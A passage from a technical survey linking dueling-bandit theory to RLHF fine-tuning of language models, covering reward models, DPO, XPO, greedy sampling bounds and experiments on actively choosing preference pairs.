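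The tests do not confirm the theorem, because none of them comes near the minimum T. The error bars are also much narrower than the theory requires. On Ackley, where lambda is 0.05 and kappa is about 22, the theorem's beta for the first round would be at least 12 at 95% confidence, but the experiment used 1. On the Yelp data, Kayal and colleagues chose beta separately for each algorithm from five values up to 2. The best value for MaxMinLCB was 2, the largest they tried, so a larger one might have improved its result.

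The result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments of Pásztor and colleagues, in which MaxInP performed poorly on almost every problem. MR-LPF uses nearly the same rule but removes actions less often and discards old answers, so one would expect it to do worse. The cause remains unclear because the two sets of experiments used different kernels, penalties and error bars, and neither included both MR-LPF and MaxInP.

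Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran GINOP on problems with 30 actions, for 2,000 rounds and 20 trials each:

- With linear utilities of 10, 15 and 20 features, GINOP had lower regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and the Thompson sampling method of Li and colleagues.
- On the one-dimensional Ackley function, with a Matérn kernel, it clearly beat POP-BO and MaxMinLCB, while MR-LPF did about as well as GINOP.
- With a cosine utility of ten features, it beat the two algorithms from *Neural Dueling Bandits*.

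They attribute these results to the way GINOP handles kappa, and cite MR-LPF's good performance as support. This is plausible, but the algorithms also differ in how they choose pairs and how wide their error bars are. The tests also almost certainly used a much smaller log-likelihood threshold for GINOP than its theorem requires, so the guarantee does not cover the good results. In the linear test, the theorem's threshold would be above 5,000. A function that gives every action the same utility has a total log-loss of only 1,386 on 2,000 answers, so the algorithm could never rule it out with that threshold.

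The Ackley test may also be weak evidence about kernels. The 30 actions are evenly spaced from -5 to 5, about 0.34 apart, and the kernel's length-scale is 0.1. Neighbouring actions have a kernel value of 0.013, which makes them practically unrelated. Unless Ben Yahmed and colleagues rescaled the interval, which they do not mention, the algorithms were in effect searching a list of 30 separate options. Neither paper includes a more direct test of these theories, which would vary the range of the utilities, and with it kappa, while keeping the error bars comparable.

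## How does this model describe the fine-tuning of language models on human feedback?

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes these distributions so that people prefer the resulting responses. In the standard method, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the bandit problem, the responses correspond to actions and the comparison to a duel between them. The other parts of the bandit problem also have counterparts in RLHF.

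| Dueling bandit | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Context | Prompt |
| Action | Response |
| Preference feedback | The annotator's choice |
| Utility function f | How good people find each response |
| Estimate of f | Reward model |

The best response depends on the prompt, so the utility becomes f(c, x) for a prompt c and a response x, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to f for each prompt doesn't change any of their answers. The comparisons therefore don't show whether the best response to one prompt is better than the best response to another.

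With 100,000 possible tokens at each of 200 positions, there are 100,000^200 = 10^1000 possible responses. This number is finite, but a learner could try only a tiny fraction of them, so methods that search through all pairs of actions, such as MR-LPF, are unusable. The learner has to infer the utility of most responses from similar ones, as it does on a continuous region.

Some tasks don't need annotators because a program can check the response, for example by running tests on code. The learner then receives a value directly, and the problem is an ordinary bandit.

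### The same loss, with a network in place of the kernel

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe the three steps behind InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI presented in 2022. The developers first pretrained a language model on text. They then trained a reward model on annotators' rankings, and finally tuned the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model minimises

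- sum over i of log s(f(c_i, x_i+) - f(c_i, x_i-)),

where x_i+ is the response that the annotator preferred and x_i- is the other one. This is the preference loss used earlier with kernels, without the penalty on the norm. Christiano and colleagues had used it for RLHF in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues used it for InstructGPT.

The function f is now a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. For their analysis, Zhu and colleagues remove the last layer of the pretrained model, use the output of the remaining layers as fixed features and fit only the weights on them, which gives the linear utility from earlier. Their bound on the estimation error is of order kappa sqrt(d/n) for d features and n comparisons. With 4,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, sqrt(d/n) is 0.2, and kappa makes the bound at least four times as large. InstructGPT's training also changed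 the features, a case the linear theory does not cover.

InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses at once. The developers split each ranking of K responses into K(K - 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four gives six comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent. Zhu and colleagues show that the estimate still converges to the true weights if annotators build their ranking from the top down, choosing each response from those remaining with probability proportional to exp(f). Fitting the whole ranking directly is more precise than fitting the pairs when there is a lot of data.

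### Where the mapping fails

A bandit learner chooses each pair after seeing all previous answers, but developers of language models usually collect comparisons in large batches, and often fix the whole data set before training starts. When the data set is fixed, the learner cannot choose which responses the annotators compare, so the selection rules of the earlier sections do not apply.

Most of those rules also search for the action that maximises some score. A language model cannot search 10^1000 responses, so it samples from a distribution over them. Training changes this distribution, which reinforcement learning calls the *policy*. The goal is a policy whose samples are good on average.

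A bad choice also has different consequences in the two problems. A diner who gets a bad meal suffers the regret personally, whereas an annotator who reads a bad response only loses some time. The goal of fine-tuning is a good final model, so simple regret describes it better than cumulative regret. An exception is when a developer collects comparisons from users during normal use.

Finally, developers usually maximise f minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, typically the model before RLHF. The reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those that annotators compared, and the penalty keeps the tuned model from exploiting the reward model's errors on other responses. The penalty also changes the solution to the optimisation problem.

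### The best policy under the penalty

Consider a single prompt and write pi(x) for the probability of response x under the tuned model, and pi_ref(x) for its probability under the reference model. The regularised objective is

J(pi) = sum over x of pi(x) [f(x) - beta log(pi(x) / pi_ref(x))].

The first part is the average utility. The second is beta times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, which is zero if the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. The constant beta sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the error-bar multiplier beta_t.

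To find the best policy, define

pi*(x) = pi_ref(x) exp(f(x)/beta) / Z,

where Z is the sum of pi_ref(x) exp(f(x)/beta) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for f(x) and substituting it into the objective gives

J(pi) = beta log Z - beta KL(pi, pi*).

The first term does not depend on pi, and the second is largest when pi = pi*. The optimal policy pi* is therefore the reference policy with each probability multiplied by the exponential of the scaled utility. For any other policy pi, the objective is lower by beta KL(pi, pi*).

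Suppose three responses A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and -1, and the reference model generates them with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | -0.20 |
| Optimal, beta = 1 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Optimal, beta = 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Optimal, beta = 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | almost 0 | 1.00 |

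The optimal policy is random, unlike the best action in a bandit. As beta falls, it concentrates on the best response, at a rate that depends on the reference model. If the best response, A, had a reference probability of one in a million and B had 0.6, the optimal policy would choose A only 3.5% of the time at beta = 0.1, but 99.9% of the time at beta = 0.05.

### Training without a separate reward model

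The formula for pi* also works in reverse. If we know the optimal policy, we can recover the utility:

f(x) = beta log(pi*(x) / pi_ref(x)) + beta log Z.

Z depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels when we subtract the utilities of two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 for direct preference optimisation (DPO). As Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, write it, DPO chooses the policy that minimises

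- sum over i of log s(beta log[pi(x_i+)/pi_ref(x_i+)] - beta log[pi(x_i-)/pi_ref(x_i-)]).

The DPO loss is the same preference loss, with the utilities computed from the language model itself. If the set of policies contains every reweighting of the reference policy that the reward model could produce, then fitting a reward model and exactly maximising the regularised objective gives the same result as DPO.

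The probabilities have to change a lot to represent a clear preference. With beta = 0.1, a model that doubles the probability of one response and halves that of the other predicts that the first wins only 53.5% of the time. To predict 90%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. Spread over 200 tokens, this is an increase of only about 12% per token.

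DPO is simpler than the two-step method because it doesn't need a separate network or a reinforcement learning algorithm. But it trains only on the responses in the data set, whereas the two-step method generates new responses and scores them with the reward model. Xie and colleagues cite several experiments in which this limitation made DPO on fixed data perform worse than the two-step method.

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

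A learner with fixed data cannot correct a mistake by trying an action again. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and -1, and the data contain many comparisons of A with B but only one of C with B. C wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If C wins, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its utility is as high as the model allows, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate chooses C. The expected shortfall is about 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, and more comparisons of A with B do not reduce it.

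Zhu and colleagues prove that this problem can occur even when the data cover the best action well. They construct a case with four actions and a linear utility where a learner that maximises the plain estimate has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, for any number of comparisons.

The remedy is *pessimism*. The learner scores each policy by the lowest utility that any weights in the confidence set give it, and picks the policy with the highest score. Only differences in utility are meaningful, so the score measures the policy's lead over a fixed reference, such as the most common response in the data. In the example, the error bar for C against B is wide because it rests on one answer, so C's pessimistic score is low. The error bar for A against B shrinks as the data grow, and the learner eventually chooses A. In the four-action case, the pessimistic learner's shortfall falls as 1/sqrt(n).

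Pessimism is the reverse of the optimism in bandit algorithms. It suits fixed data, where an overestimate goes straight into the final model.

The general guarantee requires *coverage*, which means that the data must contain enough comparisons in the directions that distinguish the best policy from the reference point to make the best policy's error bar small. The data don't need to cover bad responses, because a poorly covered bad response gets a low score. If the data contain nothing similar to the best response, no method can learn that it is the best.

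Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty used for InstructGPT, which keeps the tuned model close to the original, is a practical form of pessimism. The analogy is only partial, because the penalty does not depend on how many comparisons support an estimate. Suppose C wins its single comparison, the model allows utilities up to 5, and the reference probabilities are those in the table. With beta = 0.5, the regularised policy chooses C more than 99.9% of the time. A much larger beta would make it choose C less often, but would also prevent the model from learning much about A.

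They also connect their result to *overoptimisation*, which Gao and colleagues observed in 2022. As training raises the reward model's score, the true reward first rises and then falls. A policy trained heavily to maximise the score tends to produce responses whose reward the model overestimates.

### Collecting comparisons during training

New comparisons that include the current model's responses can correct such mistakes. In online DPO, the current model generates two responses to each new prompt, an annotator or another model picks the better one, and training continues on the enlarged data set. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, because nothing encourages the model to produce unusual responses.

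They prove that passive exploration can fail with only two possible responses. For any beta below 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first exp(1/(8 beta))/2 rounds falls short by at least 1/8. That is about 6 rounds for beta = 0.05, 134,000 for beta = 0.01, and 36 billion for beta = 0.005.

The failure happens when the reference model almost never gives the better response. If the probability of that response is one in a million, the current model has to generate about 500,000 pairs, on average, before it appears. Until then, both responses in each pair are the same, so comparing them gives no information. Yet for small beta, the optimal policy would choose the better response almost every time, because the factor exp(f(x)/beta) far outweighs the low reference probability.

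Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) adds one term to the DPO loss. Each round goes as follows.

1. The current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes another.
2. An annotator picks the better one, and the algorithm adds the pair to the data.
3. The algorithm chooses the policy that minimises the DPO loss plus alpha times the sum of log pi(x) over all responses x that the reference policy has written so far.

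The extra term favours policies that give these familiar responses a lower probability, and therefore other responses a higher one. In the example, the pairs of identical responses leave the DPO loss unchanged, so only the extra term changes the policy, moving it towards the untried response. If that response loses the comparison, the DPO loss moves the policy back.

This is a form of optimism. Under the optimal policy, beta log Z equals f(x) - beta log(pi*(x)/pi_ref(x)) for every response x. Lowering the probability of a familiar response without lowering its utility is therefore the same as assuming a larger Z, and so assuming that better responses exist elsewhere. XPO does this without computing error bars, which would be very difficult for a large network.

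With the right alpha, the best policy that XPO finds in T rounds has a regularised shortfall of order

exp(2R) sqrt(C log N / T),

ignoring logarithms of T and factors that grow in proportion to the range of the rewards. R is the largest possible reward, with the smallest at 0, and N is the number of policies in the class. There is no factor of exp(1/beta), which is the improvement over online DPO. But exp(2R) is roughly the square of kappa, and it is already 22,000 for R = 5.

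The constant C, called *coverability*, measures how much the policies in the class differ. It is the smallest number for which a single distribution gives every response at least 1/C times the probability that any policy in the class gives it. C is never more than the number of responses, so it is at most 2 in the example and at most 10^1000 for language models. Xie and colleagues point out that C can be far smaller if the policies are similar, but they do not estimate it for a real model. The size of C matters because nearly all of the 10^1000 responses are gibberish, and optimism about untried responses is useful only if the model can rule out most of them without trying them.

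The theorem also assumes that step 3 finds the exact minimum. The extra term makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to become harder as beta falls, although exploration matters most when beta is small.

The XPO experiments used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and three rounds, each with a large batch of comparisons. A preference model judged the comparisons instead of people. XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 without the extra term. According to the paper, scores can differ by 3 to 4 points between repeated training runs, so these gains could be due to chance.

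### Why the penalty can replace exploration

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the learner may not need optimism. In each round, the algorithm samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and collects a preference between them. It then fits the utility by maximum likelihood and uses the optimal policy for that estimate, as if the estimate were exact. Its regret grows as log T, whereas ordinary bandits have a worst-case rate of sqrt(T).

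Two properties of the regularised objective make this possible. The first is that the policy never stops exploring. If all utilities are between 0 and 1, the ratio pi(x)/pi_ref(x) for any optimal policy is always between exp(-1/beta) and exp(1/beta). A greedy bandit learner that wrongly prefers B to A may never try A again, but a regularised learner with the same estimate still gives A some probability, so new comparisons can correct the error.

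The other property is that small estimation errors reduce the objective very little. In an ordinary bandit, overestimating an action by 0.2 can lead the learner to choose an action that is 0.2 worse than the best. In the regularised problem, the same error only shifts the probabilities slightly. With beta = 0.5 and the three responses from the table, overestimating A by 0.2 reduces the objective by about 0.010, and overestimating it by 0.1 reduces it by about 0.0025, because the loss is proportional to the square of the error. Estimation errors typically shrink as 1/sqrt(t), so the loss in round t shrinks as 1/t, and the total loss over T rounds grows roughly as log T.

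Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, turn these two properties into a short proof. It is simplest for direct rewards:

1. The shortfall in round t is at most 1/beta times the average squared error of the estimate, where the average is over the responses of a policy that lies between the current one and the optimal one.
2. With high probability, the squared errors of the current estimate, averaged over each earlier policy's responses and summed over the earlier rounds, come to at most a constant times log(N T/delta). N is the number of candidate utility functions.
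3. Any two policies of this form differ by a factor of at most exp(2/beta) for every response. The average in step 1 is therefore at most exp(2/beta) times the average over the earlier rounds, which is of order log(N T/delta)/t.
4. Adding up all rounds gives regret of order (1/beta) exp(2/beta) log T log(N T/delta).

Wang and colleagues prove the same rate for Bradley-Terry comparisons. Their bound has a factor of log T where the earlier bound by Wu and colleagues has the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which none can be predicted from the ones before it. The eluder dimension can be very large for neural networks. The new proof doesn't need it because earlier policies gave every response at least some minimum probability, so no comparison can be completely new.

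This regret counts only the current policy's response. The other response always comes from the reference policy, which never improves, so the total would usually grow in proportion to T under the average regret of the earlier sections, which counts both actions. The result therefore suits a developer who cares about the tuned model, but not a service whose users have to read both responses.

### What the logarithm hides

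The factor exp(2/beta) is 7.4 for beta = 1, but about 485 million for beta = 0.1. With beta = 0.1, the bound drops below the trivial limit of 2 per round only after about 2 trillion comparisons, even if we ignore constant factors and the size of the class.

The bounds in Wu and colleagues' main text show only a factor of exp(1/beta). According to Wang and colleagues, the full proof gives (1/beta) exp(2/beta) for Bradley-Terry preferences. For general preferences, which need not come from a utility function, it contains a term of (1/beta)³ exp(9/beta), or about 10^42 when beta = 0.1. Wang and colleagues' analysis reduces this to (1/beta) exp(3/beta), or about 10^14 for the same beta.

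Fixed data sets have the same problem. Wu and colleagues show that maximum likelihood without pessimism gets within epsilon of the regularised optimum if the number of comparisons is at least

(6/beta) exp(2/beta + 1) C log(N/delta) / epsilon,

where C now measures how well the data cover the pairs that the reference policy would produce. Halving the error takes only twice as many comparisons, instead of the usual four times. With C = 1, N = 1,000, delta = 0.05 and epsilon = 0.01, the formula gives about 120,000 comparisons for beta = 1 and about 80 trillion for beta = 0.1.

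This is consistent with the four-action case of Zhu and colleagues, which has no KL penalty and uses a weaker form of coverage that concerns only the best action. In the example where C is compared with B only once, the data's coverage of the reference policy worsens as the number of comparisons grows, so the condition of Wu and colleagues never holds.

The result on online DPO is also compatible with logarithmic regret. Passive exploration can fail for a number of rounds exponential in 1/beta, but the constant in the greedy bound is exponential in 1/beta too, so the bound gives no guarantee during those rounds. Wu and colleagues hold beta fixed and let T grow, while Xie and colleagues focus on small beta, where the tuned model can move far from the reference.

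The assumption that utilities lie between 0 and 1 also makes the constants look smaller than they are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this assumption means the best response beats the worst only 73% of the time. If the best response to a prompt beats the worst 99% of the time, the range of utilities is 4.6 and the exponent 2/beta becomes 9.2/beta. For beta = 0.1, the factor is about 10^40.

A logarithmic rate for J does not imply a logarithmic rate for the utility f. The average utility of the optimal regularised policy is at most beta log(1/pi_ref(x*)) below that of the best response x*. If x* has a reference probability of one in a million, this bound guarantees an average utility within 0.1 of the best only when beta is about 0.007 or less, which makes exp(2/beta) about 10^120 or more.

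These are worst cases, and a good reference model can make the problem much easier. If 1% of its responses are as good as the best one, the optimal policy never raises a response's probability by more than a hundredfold, however small beta is. The proofs do not use this bound, because a policy based on a wrong estimate may still concentrate on rare responses.

A learner that uses error bars can avoid the exponential factor. Wang and colleagues give an optimistic algorithm for Bradley-Terry comparisons whose regret, ignoring logarithms, is of order D/beta or sqrt(D T), whichever is smaller, where D is the eluder dimension. Greedy sampling has the smaller bound if exp(2/beta) log T is less than D. For a million rounds, D must exceed about 100 when beta = 1 and 6.7 billion when beta = 0.1.

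Their experiment shows the same pattern on a very small problem, with direct rewards, three contexts, three actions and five candidate functions. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than an optimistic algorithm when the penalty was strong or moderate, and higher regret when it was very weak. Wu and colleagues found slightly lower regret for optimism in simulated comparisons with six actions and beta = 1. The size of the optimistic bonus may explain the difference, since a large bonus makes the algorithm keep trying actions already known to be poor. Neither experiment used a language model.

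### Tasks with many steps

A language model that books a trip or repairs a program takes many steps, and each step affects what it can do next. An annotator can compare two complete attempts, called *trajectories* or episodes, and pick the better one. The usual model adds up the utility of each step and applies the sigmoid to the difference between the two totals. The learner gets a single yes-or-no answer for each pair and has to work out which steps were responsible.

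Writing a single response also fits this description, with each token as a step. Xie and colleagues analyse XPO in this form. Their method requires each step to have a predictable result. Text meets this requirement because adding a particular token to a given text always produces the same new text. A model that searches the web or talks to a customer generally does not meet it.

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, allow random results and nonlinear utilities. They assume that both the utility of a step and the probabilities of what happens next belong to an RKHS. The algorithm fits the utility to the comparisons with a penalised logistic loss and separately estimates what each step leads to. Because the resulting trajectory is random, the algorithm cannot calculate a bonus for it in advance, so it explores by adding random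 noise to its estimates.

For K pairs of episodes and a Matérn kernel, the regret is of order

K^(1 - (b - 1)² / (2b(b + 1))), with b = 1 + 2 nu/d,

where d counts the coordinates of the situation and the action together. With nu = 5/2 and d = 2, this is K^0.80, so halving the average regret takes about 33 times as many episodes. With nu = 3/2 and d = 4, it is K^0.94, and halving the average regret takes about 140,000 times as many. The rate is still an advance, because Pavlovic and colleagues are the first to prove, for all Matérn kernels, that the average regret goes to zero with this kind of feedback.

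Kappa also grows quickly with the length of the task. If each step has a utility between 0 and 1, the total utilities of two 10-step episodes can differ by up to 10, which makes kappa about 22,000. With 20 steps, kappa is about 485 million.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) reduces the problem with linear utilities to ordinary reinforcement learning. The algorithm draws utility weights at random around the current estimate, as in Thompson sampling, and uses a standard method to find a good policy for those weights. It then compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. The regret is of order sqrt(kappa d³ T), ignoring logarithms, if the standard method finds a nearly optimal policy each time. A second version collects many trajectories before asking for comparisons and selects the most informative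 pairs, so several annotators can answer at the same time.

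## Does choosing comparisons actively improve trained language models?

A developer can generate many responses to each prompt and choose which two an annotator should compare. If some pairs teach a model more than others, choosing well could save labels. Mehta and colleagues were among the first to treat this choice as a dueling bandit problem, in 2023. The loop has five steps:

1. Generate several responses to each prompt in a batch.
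2. Estimate the utility of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. Pick two responses per prompt with a selection rule.
4. Ask an annotator which of the two is better.
5. Retrain the estimate on the answers and go on to the next batch.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran this loop in *ActiveUltraFeedback* on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing preference data set. Thirty open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters wrote the responses. The only annotator was also a language model, Qwen 3 235B. It rated each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won. In a test on UltraFeedback, its ratings agreed with the recorded preference for 76.7% of the pairs. Qwen 3 235B was also one of the thirty models, so it sometimes rated its own responses. The next section covers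 corrections for biased judges.

Once the loop has labelled a pair for every prompt, the researchers use these pairs to train two new models, both starting from Tulu 3 8B. One is a reward model, which they test on RewardBench 2. The other is a language model, which they fine-tune with DPO and test on mathematics (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and general chat (AlpacaEval 2).

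### Error bars from twenty small networks

Melikidze and colleagues get error bars for a large network from an ensemble of 20 small ones. A fixed reward model with 4 billion parameters converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and each small network turns this list into a score. The average of the 20 scores is the estimated utility, and their standard deviation, sigma, is the uncertainty. The error bar is the average plus or minus beta times sigma, with beta set to 1 or 2.

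Two penalties help keep sigma a meaningful measure of uncertainty. The first pulls each network towards its own random starting weights. Without it, all 20 networks might settle on the same function, and their agreement could be mistaken for certainty. The second keeps the scores of the two compared responses centred on zero. Adding a constant to f doesn't change any comparison, so without this penalty the networks could differ by constants, which would raise sigma without reflecting real uncertainty.

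No theorem guarantees that these error bars contain the true utility. The method also treats the two responses in a pair as unrelated. If one response scores 1.0 ± 0.5 and another 0.4 ± 0.5, it puts the difference between -0.4 and 1.6. It would give an equally wide range to two nearly identical responses, whose difference must be close to zero. The dueling kernel avoids this mistake, and so would taking the standard deviation of the 20 differences in score.

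The fixed reward model had already learned from other preference data, which the label counts below leave out.

### Nine rules for picking the pair

Four of the rules in the experiment ignore the estimated utilities:

- Random picks any two of the 30 responses.
- Best-of-four pairs the highest-rated of four random responses with one of the other three.
- MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst.
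- DeltaQwen always pairs a response from Qwen 3 32B with one from Qwen 3 0.6B and assumes that the larger model wins, so it needs no labels.

Three come from dueling bandits:

- MaxMinLCB picks a leader and its strongest challenger, as described earlier.
- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random score for each response from within its error bar and picks the highest, then draws again to pick the second response.
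- InfoMax picks the pair with the widest error bar. Unlike MaxInP, the rule it adapts, it does not discard poor responses first.

The last two are new:

- Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) picks its first response as DTS does, but its second is the response with the lowest score in a new draw.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest upper chance of beating the other.

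DeltaQwen and the two new rules rely on the *delta learning hypothesis*, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. As Melikidze and colleagues describe it, the difference in quality between the two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. DeltaUCB favours weak opponents, which is a drawback in a bandit but not here, because no user has to read the weak response.

### Large gaps help the fine-tuned model

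The table shows gains over the untrained Tulu 3 8B, which averages 0.506 on the four language benchmarks and scores 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The gap is the average difference between the judge's ratings of the winner and the loser.

| Rule | Ratings per prompt | Gap | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
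| InfoMax | 2 | 0.5 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Best-of-four | 4 | 0.9 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Random | 2 | 1.0 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.6 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.8 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.3 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | – | – | +0.037 | +0.295 |

All three bandit rules did worse than Random at fine-tuning. MaxMinLCB and DTS found good responses, and even the rejected responses in their pairs have average ratings above 4.5. But DPO apparently learns little from comparing two excellent responses. The four rules with rating gaps above 1.5 gained far more, although widening the gap further made no clear difference.

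The lead over Random is too large to be chance. In five runs, DRTS gained 0.114 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.006. More than half of its lead in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges the answers. Without that benchmark, the average gain is still 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for Random. The two new rules need only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs to beat Random with 60,000.

However, DeltaQwen used no labels and did slightly better than either new rule. For DPO on these prompts, a developer could get the benefit of large gaps just by pairing a large model with a small one.

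### The reward model gains much less

A large gap is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good reward model. InfoMax did about as well as Random despite its small gap, while DeltaQwen, which has a large gap, did far worse than every other rule. Melikidze and colleagues attribute DeltaQwen's result to a lack of variety in its data. Only two models wrote the responses, so a reward model could fit the data by recognising which model wrote each response. MaxMinLCB and DTS have a different coverage problem, because their data contain few bad responses.

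DeltaUCB's lead of 0.061 over Random almost disappears in the repeated runs. Over five runs, DeltaUCB gained 0.282 on average and DRTS 0.277, compared with 0.278 for Random's single run. Tuning probably explains part of the drop. For each active rule, the researchers tried ensemble settings from a grid of 12 combinations and kept those with the best benchmark results. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and Random had no such settings to tune.

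The repeated runs may also have used settings meant for fine-tuning, which would lower the reward-model scores, but Melikidze and colleagues do not say whether they did. Either way, the results on these prompts are weak evidence that active selection gives a better reward model than random pairs.

### Other prompts and other training methods

Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment on three sets of prompts. The first had 80,000 prompts from Skywork, a data set for reward models; the second combined Skywork and UltraFeedback; and the third had 272,000 prompts from Tulu 3.

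| Prompts and trained model | Original pairs | Random | DeltaQwen | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, fine-tuned | +0.044 | +0.033 | +0.149 | +0.095 |
| Combined, fine-tuned | +0.041 | +0.041 | +0.145 | +0.105 |
| Tulu 3, fine-tuned | +0.043 | +0.052 | +0.124 | +0.114 |
| Skywork, reward model | +0.377 | +0.223 | +0.129 | +0.262 |
| Combined, reward model | +0.378 | +0.269 | +0.153 | +0.292 |
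| Tulu 3, reward model | +0.297 | +0.360 | +0.085 | +0.383 |

For fine-tuning, DeltaQwen beats DeltaUCB and DeltaUCB beats Random on every prompt set. For the reward model, DeltaUCB beats Random by 0.023 to 0.039 on these prompts, which is less than the drop in the repeated runs. The original Skywork pairs are much better than anything the loop produced from the same prompts.

The choice of training method matters even more. The researchers also tried two alternatives to DPO: IPO, which maximises the chance of beating a fixed policy, and SimPO, which adjusts a response's score for its length. With SimPO, Random gained 0.166 and DRTS 0.181. This difference could be due to chance, since SimPO scores have a standard deviation of about 0.015 between runs. With IPO, the gap was larger, with DRTS gaining 0.158 and Random 0.123, but DeltaUCB gained only 0.126.

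Random with SimPO did better on average than DRTS with DPO, but only because of AlpacaEval 2. DeltaQwen fell behind Random with both IPO and SimPO. DTS gained 0.128 with IPO despite its small gap, so the benefit of large gaps depends partly on using DPO. MaxMinLCB gained less than 0.01 with either IPO or SimPO.

All these results are for one base model with 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to other models.

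### What a saved label costs

Random selection needs only two responses per prompt, while the active rules choose from 30. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating all the responses to the UltraFeedback prompts took 600 GPU hours, rating them took another 600, and the selection loop took 32. In practice, the judge would rate only the two chosen responses per prompt, which would reduce the rating time to about 40 GPU hours.

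If GPU time is proportional to the number of responses, Random needs about 80 GPU hours, 40 to generate its pairs and 40 to rate them. An active rule needs about 672, or 112 if it uses only a sixth of the prompts. With a model as the annotator, active selection on a sixth of the prompts therefore takes more GPU time than labelling six times as many random pairs. With human annotators, rating takes no GPU time, so the active rule needs about 105 GPU hours for a sixth of the prompts and Random about 40 for all of them. The extra 65 or so GPU hours would replace 50,000 human judgments, which is worthwhile. This saving is a projection, though, because human answers may be noisier than the judge's or follow different preferences.

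### Uncertainty from the model's own gradients

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty with the language model being trained. It applies the gradient-based error bar from *Neural Dueling Bandits* to the utility that DPO computes from that model. A pair counts as uncertain if the gradients of its two responses differ in a direction that few earlier pairs have covered.

Full gradients would be as large as the model, so Lin and colleagues compute them only for a small set of added weights, compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, and rescale it to length 1. The theorem requires very wide, fully connected networks, and they acknowledge that one step remains unproven for transformers, the architecture of language models. Rescaling also departs from the theorem, whose error bar depends on the length of the gradients. They justify rescaling inconsistently,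 stating in one place that longer responses have smaller gradients and in another that they have larger ones.

In each round, the current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and the method picks 50 pairs to label. The method therefore also chooses which prompts to use, whereas ActiveUltraFeedback labels one pair for every prompt. A reward model trained on human preferences supplies the labels.

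The tests covered three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions. ActiveDPO generally achieved a higher average reward than Random and two earlier active methods, although in one test the methods were about equal by the last round. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's size, saying that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models. If that trend continues beyond 7 billion parameters, the gains may not carry over to the much larger models that companies deploy.

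The tests of ActiveDPO cover a variety of models that Melikidze and colleagues' tests lack, but the grading is weaker. The reward model that labels the pairs also grades the results, so a higher score may partly mean that the language model has learned the reward model's errors. APO, one of the two earlier methods, was also at a disadvantage because it kept choosing from old responses while the others received new ones from the improved model. Random received new responses too, but it uses much less computation than ActiveDPO. For every label it requests, ActiveDPO generates 60 responses and computes their gradients, while Random needs only two responses and no gradients.

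Another experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that pairs that are good for training one model may be bad for training another. They fine-tuned two copies of the same 2-billion-parameter model on different texts and then trained both on each of three preference data sets. The data set that gave one copy its best win rate gave the other its worst. This is a reason to measure uncertainty with the model being trained, as ActiveDPO does, rather than with a separate reward model.

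### The case for near-ties

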